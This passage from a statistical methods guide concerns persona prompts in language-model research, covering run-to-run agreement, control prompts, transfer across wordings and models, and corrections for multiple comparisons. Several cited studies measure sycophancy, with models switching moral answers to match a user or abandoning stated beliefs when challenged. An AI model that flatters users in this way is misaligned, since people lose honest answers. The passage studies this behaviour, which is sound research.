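| Chair | All three runs agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
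|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs agreed with themselves only about 4 points more than expected by chance, compared with 25 points for the chair without a persona. Most of their extra agreement came from giving nearly every patient the same ruling. A chair that always chose to operate would agree with itself perfectly, even though it ignored the patient's condition.

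The kappa values are too imprecise to show that the personas left chance-corrected agreement unchanged. The 95% interval for the autocratic chair runs from −0.07 to 0.48. If one of its 60 rulings had flipped and made a split case unanimous, kappa would have risen from 0.20 to 0.30. Bai and colleagues added this analysis after fixing their plan and label it exploratory. They regard the comparison with chance-level agreement as the more direct evidence.

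Extra agreement between runs can hide the omission of a competing diagnosis, as it did in one case. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and the possible causes included a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair reached three different rulings in three runs. With the autocratic persona, it chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned hydrocephalus. The patient's real doctors had also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and a year later they treated the hydrocephalus with a shunt. This one outcome can't show which ruling was best.

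### Describing a trait and acting on it

Many persona studies use questionnaires, which measure how a model describes itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models also behaved as their personas implied. It gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy by checking whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when it was presented again with a user's opposing opinion. It also gave them a persona with strong self-control and measured risk-taking in a game where a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over.

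The analysis used a model's scores to predict whether its prompt had contained the persona. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 36. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on how the researchers wrote the persona. Self-reported self-control also clearly predicted whether its persona was present, but risk-taking was never a significant predictor.

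When a persona prompt describes an agreeable person, a questionnaire item about agreeableness nearly repeats the prompt, so a model can answer it correctly by restating what it has just read. Similarly, if we asked a model playing a nurse whether it cares about patients, we would learn little about how it will rate a cap on waiting times.

The behavioural tests have weaknesses too. Han and colleagues chose them because the traits predict the behaviour they measure in people, but a person can be agreeable without giving way on a moral question. The study also left out reasoning models, and the models it did test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

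*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) found a similar gap in a strategy game. Personas made little difference to the heuristics that guided play unless a personality questionnaire translated each persona into specific choices. The clinical chairs, by contrast, changed their decisions in response to traits alone, possibly because their descriptions concerned how a person makes decisions, which was what the task required.

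### This persona or any extra text?

A persona prompt also makes the input longer and may introduce a topic or historical period. Either change could shift the answers, regardless of who the persona is. A length-matched control replaces the persona description with neutral text of the same length, and a shuffled control replaces it with material about other personas.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used both controls in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to study what happens inside a model when it plays someone like Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, so a higher score means the activations look more like those for true statements.

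For each of 15 historical personas, they wrote two sets of 120 statements that are false today. The persona would have believed one set, which for Darwin included the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. The persona would have rejected the other set, which covered similar topics. The main measure, called the protection gap, compares how the two sets of scores move when the model takes on the persona:

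protection gap = change for the believed statements − change for the rejected statements

In one condition, Llama 3.3 70B first read 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name. Scores fell by 0.50 for the believed statements and by 1.38 for the rejected ones, which gives a gap of −0.50 − (−1.38) = +0.88. A positive gap can therefore occur when the believed statements only fall less, so it doesn't mean that the model came to treat the persona's beliefs as true. The probe may also track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

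The controls show how much of the gap depended on the particular person:

| Text before the statement | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the persona's own life | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about the other personas' lives | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

In Llama, neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced about 40% of the full gap, and facts about the wrong people produced about three quarters. Only the remaining 0.21 points required the matching biography. This may understate the matching biography's effect, since some of the other personas came from the same period. In Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

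According to the paper's main text, the controls "do not reproduce the effect", which is true of Qwen but only partly true of Llama. Qwen's results with the two neutral texts differed by about 2 points, more than the effect of the matching biography. A single control text can therefore be misleading, so researchers need several, just as they need several wordings of a persona.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether a model stands by what it says in character. They trained Llama on 300 in-character answers per persona. They then had it state one of the persona's beliefs and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended false beliefs from the persona's era 14% of the time and true ones 65% of the time. It often backed down while staying in character, so a single in-character statement is weak evidence of a stable conclusion.

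In the policy example, suppose a 60-word description of a nurse raises the average rating by 0.5 points compared with no persona. If 60 words about Antarctica raise it by 0.2 points and descriptions of people in other jobs raise it by 0.4, only 0.1 points of the 0.5-point increase are specific to the nurse.

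## Does a persona effect hold for new wordings, tasks and models?

Suppose the nurse prompt raises ratings of hospital proposals by 0.5 points, and the increase remains after every control so far. The experiment still used particular wording, a particular list of proposals and one model, and repeating it unchanged can't show whether the effect depends on those choices.

A held-out test can show whether a persona effect extends beyond the material used to estimate it. The researcher estimates the effect on part of the material, writes down what it implies for the rest, and only then looks at the rest. The held-out part can be new wordings, new items or a different model. Treating wordings as a random factor estimates how much the result varies across similar wordings, but not across kinds of wording that nobody sampled.

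The researcher also has to decide whether the effect's direction, size or pattern should recur. An effect can keep its direction while its size halves. Its average size can also stay the same while the pattern changes, for instance if the nurse persona favours hospitals under one wording and schools under another.

### Same decisions, different stories

*The Story Shapes the Agent* uses the same ten persona descriptions in three games, so a persona effect found in one task can be checked in the others. The model plays a student tracing a disease, an engineer fixing an IT fault or a detective in a Victorian mansion. In each role it can read documents, talk to people, run tests or move. The personas are learning styles, such as one that reads carefully and one that prefers conversation. Three models each played seven scenarios of each game three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890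 sessions.

The story had a large effect on what the models did. These are GPT-4o's average shares of actions:

| Action | Disease | IT fault | Mansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talk | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Test | 6% | 7% | 19% |

All three models read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. For these three actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona. For moving, the persona explained slightly more than the story in Llama 3.1 70B. The IT game had five people to talk to and the others had seven, but that difference is too small to explain a fall from 29% to 6%.

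Part of that lead may come from the choice of personas, since ten learning styles may differ less from one another than a hospital drama differs from a helpdesk. Within a single story, the personas had strong effects. They explained up to 64% of the variance in behaviour in the IT game, and in some comparisons success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. A researcher who ran only one game would have found large, repeatable persona effects and had no reason to doubt them.

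### What carried over between the stories

The researchers trained a classifier to identify the persona from 16 measures of behaviour. When they trained and tested it on the same story, it was right just under a third of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they tested it on a different story, accuracy fell to 10.4%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that gives every session the same label would score exactly 10%, and this one came close to doing that. After training on the IT game, it labelled 97% of the disease sessions as the conversational persona, probably because an ordinary amount of talking in the disease game would be extreme in the IT game. The same label dominated in four of the six combinations of training and test story. So raw behaviour doesn't identify a persona in a new story, but the personas may still differ from one another there. For example,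 if a new list of proposals is unpopular, a nurse can rate it lower than an economist rated the old list and still rate every new proposal higher than the economist does.

A fairer measure removes the story's own average first. For each behaviour, the researchers computed

z = (persona's average − average over all personas in that story) / standard deviation across personas

They then correlated each persona's 16 z-scores between stories and averaged the three correlations to get a consistency index. An index of 1 means that the persona differs from the others in the same way in every story. When they shuffled the persona labels, 95% of the values fell below 0.33. Whether a persona's effect carried over to a new story depended on the model. At least five personas exceeded 0.33 in Llama, where the conversational persona reached 0.80, but none did in GPT-4o, where the highest value was 0.28.

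In GPT-4o, the conversational persona lost 95% of its consistency when its action words were replaced. "Conversation and discussion", for instance, became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". But consistency fell only from 0.22 to 0.01, and shuffled labels can produce 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.04 to 0.38, so the action words probably mattered, but the percentage lost is very imprecise. The new version is also much harder to read, which could have weakened the effect by itself. A second persona lost 57% of its consistency after a similar rewrite, falling from 0.86 to 0.37. This replication is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere reports a consistency of about zero for the same persona in GPT-4o.

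Even when the researchers named a type of action and told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to it, the share it reached differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

They also built a fourth game, about a problem in a restaurant kitchen, and predicted beforehand that it would produce more talking than the average of the first three. It did (21% compared with 18%). Adding this game hardly changed the ranking of personas by consistency (a correlation of 0.95), but half of the story pairs in the new ranking were also in the old one, so some of that agreement was guaranteed.

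### Predicting effects under a new wording

The games test whether a persona is recognisable in a new task. Zhou and colleagues used a more exact test, checking whether the measured effect of an attribute predicts its effect in a new setting. They varied 57 attributes, including age, risk tolerance and religious belief, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version with further training.

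Every question has two options, A and B, and the study records the model's preference as log odds:

log odds = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

The effect of an attribute is the change in log odds when only that attribute changes, say from low to high risk tolerance. A probability of 50% for A gives log odds of 0, 73% gives 1, 88% gives 2 and 95% gives 3, so a move from 73% to 88% counts as much as one from 88% to 95%, where there is less room to move.

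A gain is the number by which you multiply an effect in one setting to get the effect in another. If high risk tolerance shifts the log odds by 0.5 under one prompt and by 1.0 under another, the gain from the first to the second is 2.

The version of the test closest to ordinary persona research uses one finished model. Zhou and colleagues measured the effects under the original prompt, changed the wording, and predicted the new effects in three ways. They reused the old effects unchanged, multiplied them all by one number, or refitted a separate gain for each attribute and type of question. They fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and scored the predictions on 45 others:

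score = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect at all scores 0.

| Model | Old effects unchanged | One multiplier | Refitted gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

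Much of each persona effect remained. In Qwen3, the effect changed mainly in strength, since rescaling the old measurement by a single multiplier raised the score from 0.28 to 0.81. But even a score of 0.70 means a typical error of √0.30, or about 55%, of the typical effect, so the old measurement is only a rough guide to any single answer. In all six models, refitting worked better than reusing the old measurement unchanged.

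This rewording was a bigger change than replacing "You are a nurse" with "You work as a nurse". It described the persona in the third person and asked for the respondent's choice, so the model had to predict someone's answer instead of answering in character. Some of the loss may therefore come from the change of task, and a closer paraphrase might produce a smaller loss.

### Why an old pattern can be worse than none

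In Zhou and colleagues' main analysis, the gains instead describe how training changed each attribute's effect relative to the base model. The researchers learned a pattern of gains under the old prompts and applied it to the new wording, with one scaling factor to adjust its overall strength. Refitting the gains on the new wording predicted better in all six pairs, by 0.8 to 3.9 hundredths of the score. In at least three pairs, the old pattern predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes.

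A single scaling factor can raise or lower all the gains together, but it can't change which attributes have the larger ones. Suppose two attributes each have an effect of 1 in the base model. Under the old wording, the gains are 1.1 for age and 0.9 for religion, and under the new wording they are 0.9 and 1.1. The best scaling factor for the old pattern is 0.98, which predicts 1.08 and 0.88, each off by about 0.2. Predicting 1.0 for both attributes is off by 0.1 each. Keeping the old pattern gives about four times the squared error of ignoring it, while refitting the gains to the new wording would leave no error.

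A common measure of similarity would miss the problem. Without subtracting the mean, the correlation between the two patterns is

(1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 0.98

It is high only because all the gains are close to 1. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.1 and −0.1 under the old wording and −0.1 and +0.1 under the new one, which gives a correlation of −1. In the real data, when both the wording and the solved examples changed, subtracting the mean lowered the correlations from 0.97–0.99 to 0.15–0.63. The attributes kept some of their pattern of relative gains, but far less than the original correlations suggest.

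In the policy example, too, if some proposals are popular with everyone, the nurse's ratings under two wordings will correlate strongly across the 50 proposals even if the persona has no effect. Correlating the differences between the nurse's and economist's ratings removes this shared popularity.

The old pattern remained more useful after other changes to the prompt. When only the solved examples changed, it did better than a single multiplier in four of six pairs. In a separate study, it stayed useful across five country contexts in all five models. Refitting needs enough data. With eight questions per attribute, refitting typically did worse than the rescaled old pattern, but with 64 it did better in all twelve settings.

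### Other models and longer descriptions

A model's persona effects are harder to predict from another model's effects than from its own effects under an earlier wording. Zhou and colleagues used each trained model to predict each of the others, scaling the predicted effects by a single multiplier to match their strength. The median score was 0.47, compared with 0.70 to 0.82 for the same model after rewording. The highest score between models, 0.70, came from using Tülu 3 to predict Llama 3.1, which shares its base model. A nurse effect found in one model is a reasonable hypothesis about another, but the researcher has to measure it again.

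A trait's effect can also depend on the rest of the persona description. When Zhou and colleagues put a trait into a full personal profile, its effect in the base models shrank to between 2% and 10% of what it had been alone. In the base version of Qwen2.5, switching from a 16-bit to a 32-bit number format changed the measured effects by more than their typical size. The study's design doesn't show whether the profile's length, the trait's position in it or the other information caused the drop. A result for "You are a nurse" may not apply to a two-page biography that mentions nursing once.

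### Stronger responses and human answers

A model that responds strongly to personas does not necessarily imitate people better. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of eight models on American survey questions. In six of the eight comparisons, the version whose answers varied most with the persona matched human answers less closely than the version chosen for how well it matched them.

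The measure of fit is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each person's actual answer. Overconfidence increases the loss. If 60% of a group says yes and the model gives yes a probability of 99%, the loss is 1.85, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 guess. In Qwen2.5, choosing the more responsive version added 1.26 to the loss on questions compared by age and sex.

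The more responsive version was always the one with further training, so the comparison can't separate responsiveness from the other effects of training. Most of its disadvantage came from overconfidence. After the researchers fitted one temperature per model to human answers, choosing the more responsive version made the result at most 0.005 worse.

Adjusting the temperature can't correct a model that reverses the difference between two groups. On 141 differences between groups, such as married and unmarried people, the models with further training got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time. Results from one half of the human respondents predicted the direction in the other half 95% of the time. The base models scored 54% to 70%, so the further training didn't cause these errors.

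### Two effects that kept their direction

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* checked its results under three wordings of the prompt, with two models answering 100 questions about personal relationships as native speakers of 12 languages. Of the 17 linguistic differences between the persona's advice and native-language advice, 14 kept their direction, and the three that flipped were not significant. Under all three wordings, the persona also gave less practical guidance on all eight measures and recommended confrontation more often.

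But all three wordings were compared with the same native-language answers. Even if the persona had done nothing, its English answers would have differed from those answers, and in the same direction each time. The full study, with 600 questions and eight models, suggests that the choice of comparison matters. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English, 32.3% with the persona and 28.8% in the other languages. The persona's rate was 3.5 points above the native-language rate but 1.8 points below the ordinary English rate. Testing the persona's own effect requires comparing each wording with English answers given without a persona.

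Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, compared two opposite personas directly. One prompt described a highly conscientious person, and the other described someone "extremely messy", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". The researchers varied the tone (academic, poetic or childlike, for example), the order of the adjectives, the closing text and the random sampling. The high-conscientiousness persona had the higher average on all of these tests:

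| Test | High | Low | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.9% | 66.5% | 2.10 |
| Everyday moral judgments (ETHICS) | 69.2% | 54.9% | 2.29 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.2% | 82.2% | 0.95 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 84.9% | 82.3% | 1.22 |

Fitz and colleagues computed Cohen's d, a standardised effect size, from scores pooled across all prompt variants and random seeds. The denominator therefore includes variance from wording, as it should. A d of about 2 means that the gap between the mean scores is about twice the standard deviation, which is good evidence that the effect isn't due to one particular tone or order of adjectives.

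The pooled d is less useful as a measure of size, because it depends on the mix of wordings and repeats. Suppose the true gap is 6 points, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 across wordings and 1 across repeats of the same prompt. Ten wordings with one run each give a d of about 1.0. Adding 30 repeats of one average wording shrinks the pooled standard deviation from 6.1 to 3.2 and raises d to 1.9, although the persona's effect is the same.

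The usual rule that a d of 0.8 is large also doesn't carry over, because it comes from research on people, who differ from one another far more than repeated scores from one model usually do. On hazardous biology, a gap of only 2.6 points produced a d of 1.22. The raw gaps are easier to interpret, but the paper gives two conflicting ones for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its table shows a gap of 4 points (86.2% against 82.2%), while a worked example shows a gap of 14.6 points (84.6% against 70.0%).

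Reordering the adjectives also leaves "careless" in the prompt, and a model may treat that word as an instruction to make mistakes. The test of the surgical chairs was harder because its trait-only prompts removed the words that named the actions. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that their main results rest on a single prompt template. A stronger check would be to describe the same person in new terms, such as someone who misses appointments and loses receipts, and see whether the scores still fall.

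## How do many comparisons produce false persona effects?

Checking a persona effect on new wordings, tasks and models requires more comparisons, and each one is another chance for noise to look like an effect. If two personas have the same long-run average, a test at p < 0.05 will still show a significant difference (a false positive) about once in 20 tries.

### Counting the tests

Suppose the researcher adds four personas to the nurse and the economist. Six personas form 15 pairs. Comparing every pair on each of the 50 proposals, with three models and two outcomes (the rating, and whether the justification mentions cost), takes

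15 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 4,500 tests

If no persona had any effect, about 225 of these tests would still be significant. Averaging over the proposals first would reduce the number of tests to 90 and the expected number of false positives to 4.5.

With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m:

| Tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
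| 18 | 60% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

### Eighteen personas and one baseline

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems. Each persona described the developer the model was helping, rather than a role for the model to play. The 18 personas combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience, and the researchers compared each one with the same neutral prompt. They calculate that 18 uncorrected tests have about a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive.

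That figure assumes independent tests, but these 18 all use the same neutral-prompt answers as their baseline. If the neutral prompt does well by chance, every persona looks worse. When all prompts are equally noisy, any two of the 18 differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 40%. The expected number of false positives is still 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, so fewer studies have any, but those that do have more of them on average.

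All 18 personas scored below the neutral prompt's 67.6%, by between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points. If the comparisons were independent and the personas had no effect, the chance of 18 shortfalls out of 18 would be about 1 in 262,000. But all 18 comparisons use the same neutral baseline, so one neutral run that scored high by chance could produce every shortfall. If all 19 prompts were equally good, the neutral one would come first 1 time in 19.

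The average shortfall was 1.5 points, roughly two standard errors based on the published counts. A small general effect is therefore possible, but the evidence for it comes from one run of one neutral prompt. With a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, all 18 personas scored above the neutral prompt, but that comparison is also flawed because the neutral prompt lost more answers to length limits than any persona did.

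Eight of Gemini's 18 p-values were below 0.05. After correction, only the effect for a junior non-binary developer from India remained significant (3.6 points, p = 0.0007).

### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Gupta and colleagues used three standard corrections, which all gave the same answer on their data. They can also disagree, as they do on these ten p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
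|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

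Without correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts only the 0.001.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the second p-value, 0.008, is above 0.05/9 (about 0.0056), so only one result is significant, as with Bonferroni. If the second p-value had been 0.0053, it would have been significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni.

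Benjamini-Hochberg sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05/10 by its rank, then accepts every result up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. Here that is rank 3, with a p-value of 0.012, so it accepts three results. It would still accept the second result if its p-value were 0.011, slightly above its limit of 0.010, because the third result passes.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, at 5% or less however the tests depend on one another. Holm always accepts at least as many results as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. This rate is an average over many studies, so controlling it doesn't guarantee that any of the three results accepted here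 is real.

Holm suits a study that will publish each significant persona effect as a finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false positive leads only to a follow-up experiment.

### Which tests belong together?

Every correction depends on the family, the set of tests that the researcher counts. A workable rule is to include every test that could have supported the same claim. If Gupta and colleagues claim that some persona changes Gemini's accuracy, the family has 18 tests. They also measured maintainability, complexity and style, so a claim about overall code quality would cover all four measures and 72 tests. The Bonferroni limit would then be 0.00069, and the one surviving persona, with a p-value of 0.00066, would only just pass. Adding as many tests for the second model would lower the limit to 0.00035, and that persona would fail.

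A researcher who chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values can usually find one that gives the preferred answer. The alternative is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the average gap between nurse and economist, and label everything else exploratory. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, use similar labels but assign them based on the results. They ran 60 tests of how automatic edits to prompts relate to accuracy. Eleven were significant before Benjamini-Hochberg correction and two after it. They call those two confirmatory and the rest exploratory. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 60 tests, so some of the other nine are probably real, but the data don't show which.

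Correcting for multiple comparisons only within small groups of tests still lets researchers focus on the groups with the largest effects. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice under Chilean names associated with high or low social status. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across their nine domains, three models and many measures. They then concentrated on employment, where the effects were largest. In that domain, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations. Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to low-status names, by 0.37, and a newer Qwen model showed no significant difference in tone. Both differences had p < 0.001, so chance probably doesn't explain either. But the 0.48 is probably too high, because it comes from the domain with the largest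 effects. Abeliuk and colleagues advise readers to treat the patterns across domains as descriptive.

### Five significant results out of 720

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, had four models answer MMLU questions as people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant types. They compared personas only within each category, which gives 10 pairs (1 for sex, 6 for ethnicity and 3 for migrant type). With four models and 18 subjects, that makes 720 tests. Five were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

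The correction was mild because it multiplied each p-value only by the number of pairs in the persona group. The comparison of male and female has one pair, so its p-value did not change. Correcting for all 720 tests would have required a p-value below 0.00007. The narrower correction treats the data as 216 separate families of tests. At a 5% error rate in each, about 11 families could contain a false positive by chance, so the two results that remained significant after correction are no evidence of a persona effect.

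It is more surprising that there were only five significant results to begin with, since 720 tests at p < 0.05 should give about 36 false positives. The paper does not state its threshold, and a threshold of 0.01 would reduce the expected number to about seven. However, an additional test with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the threshold was 0.05. The paper counted a gap of seven questions out of 100 between the female and male personas as significant, and the exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.016 for that gap.

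The test is a more likely explanation. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether they split evenly between the two. Each subject had only 100 questions, and at a temperature of 0.1 two personas may differ on very few. If they differ on five and the same persona is right on all five, the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only if one persona is right on at least six, so a gap of five percentage points or less can never be significant under the exact test.

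Two common versions of McNemar's test produce false positives far less often than their nominal rate of 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the actual rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. It averaged 2.0% for the exact version and 1.9% for the version with a continuity correction. With 30 pairs or fewer, both averaged about 0.9%. At these rates, 720 tests would give between 6 and 14 false positives. They recommend a variant called the mid-p test, which averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

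A test that rarely gives false positives from many comparisons also misses real effects. The five results therefore show only that any differences were too small or too inconsistent to detect with 100 questions. The personas may still have changed the models' knowledge.

The same models gave a very different number of significant results when Sorokovikova and colleagues asked them what salary a user should request, running each prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, when chance alone would produce 20. So many extra results are hard to attribute to run-to-run noise, but some could come from the wording of the prompts, since each persona was worded in only one way.

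### Why the largest effect is usually too large

Suppose a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between personas that don't differ, and reports the largest difference. The measured differences vary randomly around zero, and the largest is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. In the policy example, 50 shared proposals and ten runs gave a standard error of 0.08 points, so the persona with the largest difference would appear to raise ratings by about 0.15 points. With 100 comparisons, the largest difference would average about 2.5 standard errors above zero.

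Real effects don't remove the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. Leaving out any error that all the candidates share, the winner's measured effect exceeds its true effect on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is 1.87 for 20 candidates. Suppose the true effects of 20 personas have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the standard error is also 0.1. Then σ is 0.14 and h² is 0.5. The largest measured effect lies about 0.26 points above the average, and half of that is luck.

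Shrinkage corrects for this by multiplying each effect's distance from the average by h². The researcher can estimate h² by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the measured effects and dividing the result by that variance. Here that gives (0.02 − 0.01)/0.02 = 0.5, so the 0.26 becomes 0.13. Shrinkage improves the estimate of an effect's size but can't determine which of two similar effects is larger. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting model leaderboard scores reduced their inflation, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

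Reporting only favourable results can even reverse an effect's apparent direction. If a persona lowers ratings by one standard error, and a researcher reports it only when the measured effect is positive, the error in the reported results averages 1.53 standard errors, according to the same winner's curse paper. The persona would therefore appear to raise ratings by about half a standard error.

The surest remedy is to collect new data on the winning persona and report only the new estimate, because the noise in the new data did not affect which persona was selected. If each of the 20 personas had only one wording, the new data should also use new wordings, because a favourable wording probably produced part of the winner's lead.

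### False positives for combined attributes

The number of tests grows fastest when a study looks for effects of combined attributes, such as being both a woman and a Muslim. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested 738 such combinations in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people, each with six identity attributes, and had models predict each person's answers to 82 questionnaire items.

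Many audits report a combined effect when a persona with two attributes lies further from a reference group than a persona with either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference. That is more than 3 or 4, so the audit reports a combined effect even though the attributes don't interact.

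Rahul and colleagues measured how often this happens by building 150 datasets from real model answers. They kept the effect of each attribute and removed every interaction, so any combination a method flagged was a false positive. The common criterion flagged combinations in every dataset, 66 on average. The audits' significance tests don't help because they test whether identity matters at all, which it does in these data.

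Methods designed to detect interactions also failed, especially after the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire:

| Method | Datasets with a false flag, unrounded | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Regression for each item, ordinary standard errors | 100% | 100% |
| Regression for each item, robust standard errors | 3.3% | 99.3% |
| MAIHDA, a method from epidemiology | not tested | 96.7% |
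| PERMANOVA, a permutation test | not tested | 73.3% |
| Rahul and colleagues' own test | 4.7% | 20.0% |

Rounding can create an interaction. If a hidden score is 2.2 and two attributes each add 0.2, either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The figures for rounded answers exclude flags where rounding alone would create a detectable interaction. Counting those flags as false raises the rate for the researchers' own test from 20% to 40%.

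Their test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combinations in the models' real answers, while the common criterion with its usual significance test flagged 52. Only about nine appeared on both lists. When five of the models responded to roughly 5,000 new people, 52% of the flagged combinations were significant again. The rest could still be real effects, since the new sample was half the size, which makes weak effects easier to miss.

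### Errors that correction cannot repair

The regression with ordinary standard errors included a Bonferroni correction for about 50,000 to 60,000 tests, but it still found at least one false effect in every unrounded dataset. Replacing Bonferroni with Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg left the rate at 100%. Robust standard errors, which allow some groups' answers to be noisier than others', reduced it to 3.3%. The corrections failed because they change only the threshold for a p-value, so they don't fix p-values that are too small because the standard error is too small.

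Ignoring variation in wording causes the same error. In the earlier example with one wording per persona, the paired test over proposals gave a false positive about 75% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 18 tests should lower each test's false positive rate to 0.28%, but here the rate falls only to 62%. Even a correction for 720 tests leaves it at 51%.

Rahul and colleagues found this problem in their own audit, which placed each person in one of 50 short scenes, such as a queue at a public office. In all 13 open models, the largest scene effect on single items exceeded the largest identity attribute effect. An analysis that ignored the scenes had a family-wise error rate of up to 23.5% instead of 5%. Adding the scene to the statistical model lowered the rate to about 5%, and nearly all the flagged combinations stayed significant.

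That adjustment covers only the 50 scenes in the study. Rahul and colleagues also tested 12 models with two rewordings of the whole prompt. With the original wording, seven of the 12 attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the separate effects of being queer and being transgender would predict. Five models did so with one rewording, and only one did with the other.

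## What does pre-registration fix when experiments are cheap to repeat?

A correction for multiple comparisons can cover only the tests the researcher counts. If a researcher tried ten pairs of nurse and economist prompts and published only one, readers wouldn't know to correct for the other nine.

We assumed earlier that equivalent wordings typically shift a persona's average rating up or down by 0.3 points. Even if the personas have no effect, the one of ten fixed nurse-economist prompt pairs that most favours the nurse will show a gap of about 0.65 points on average. If the researcher can match any of the ten nurse prompts with any of the ten economist prompts, the largest gap averages 0.92 points. Rerunning the selected prompts won't reveal the problem, because they give nearly the same gap every time.

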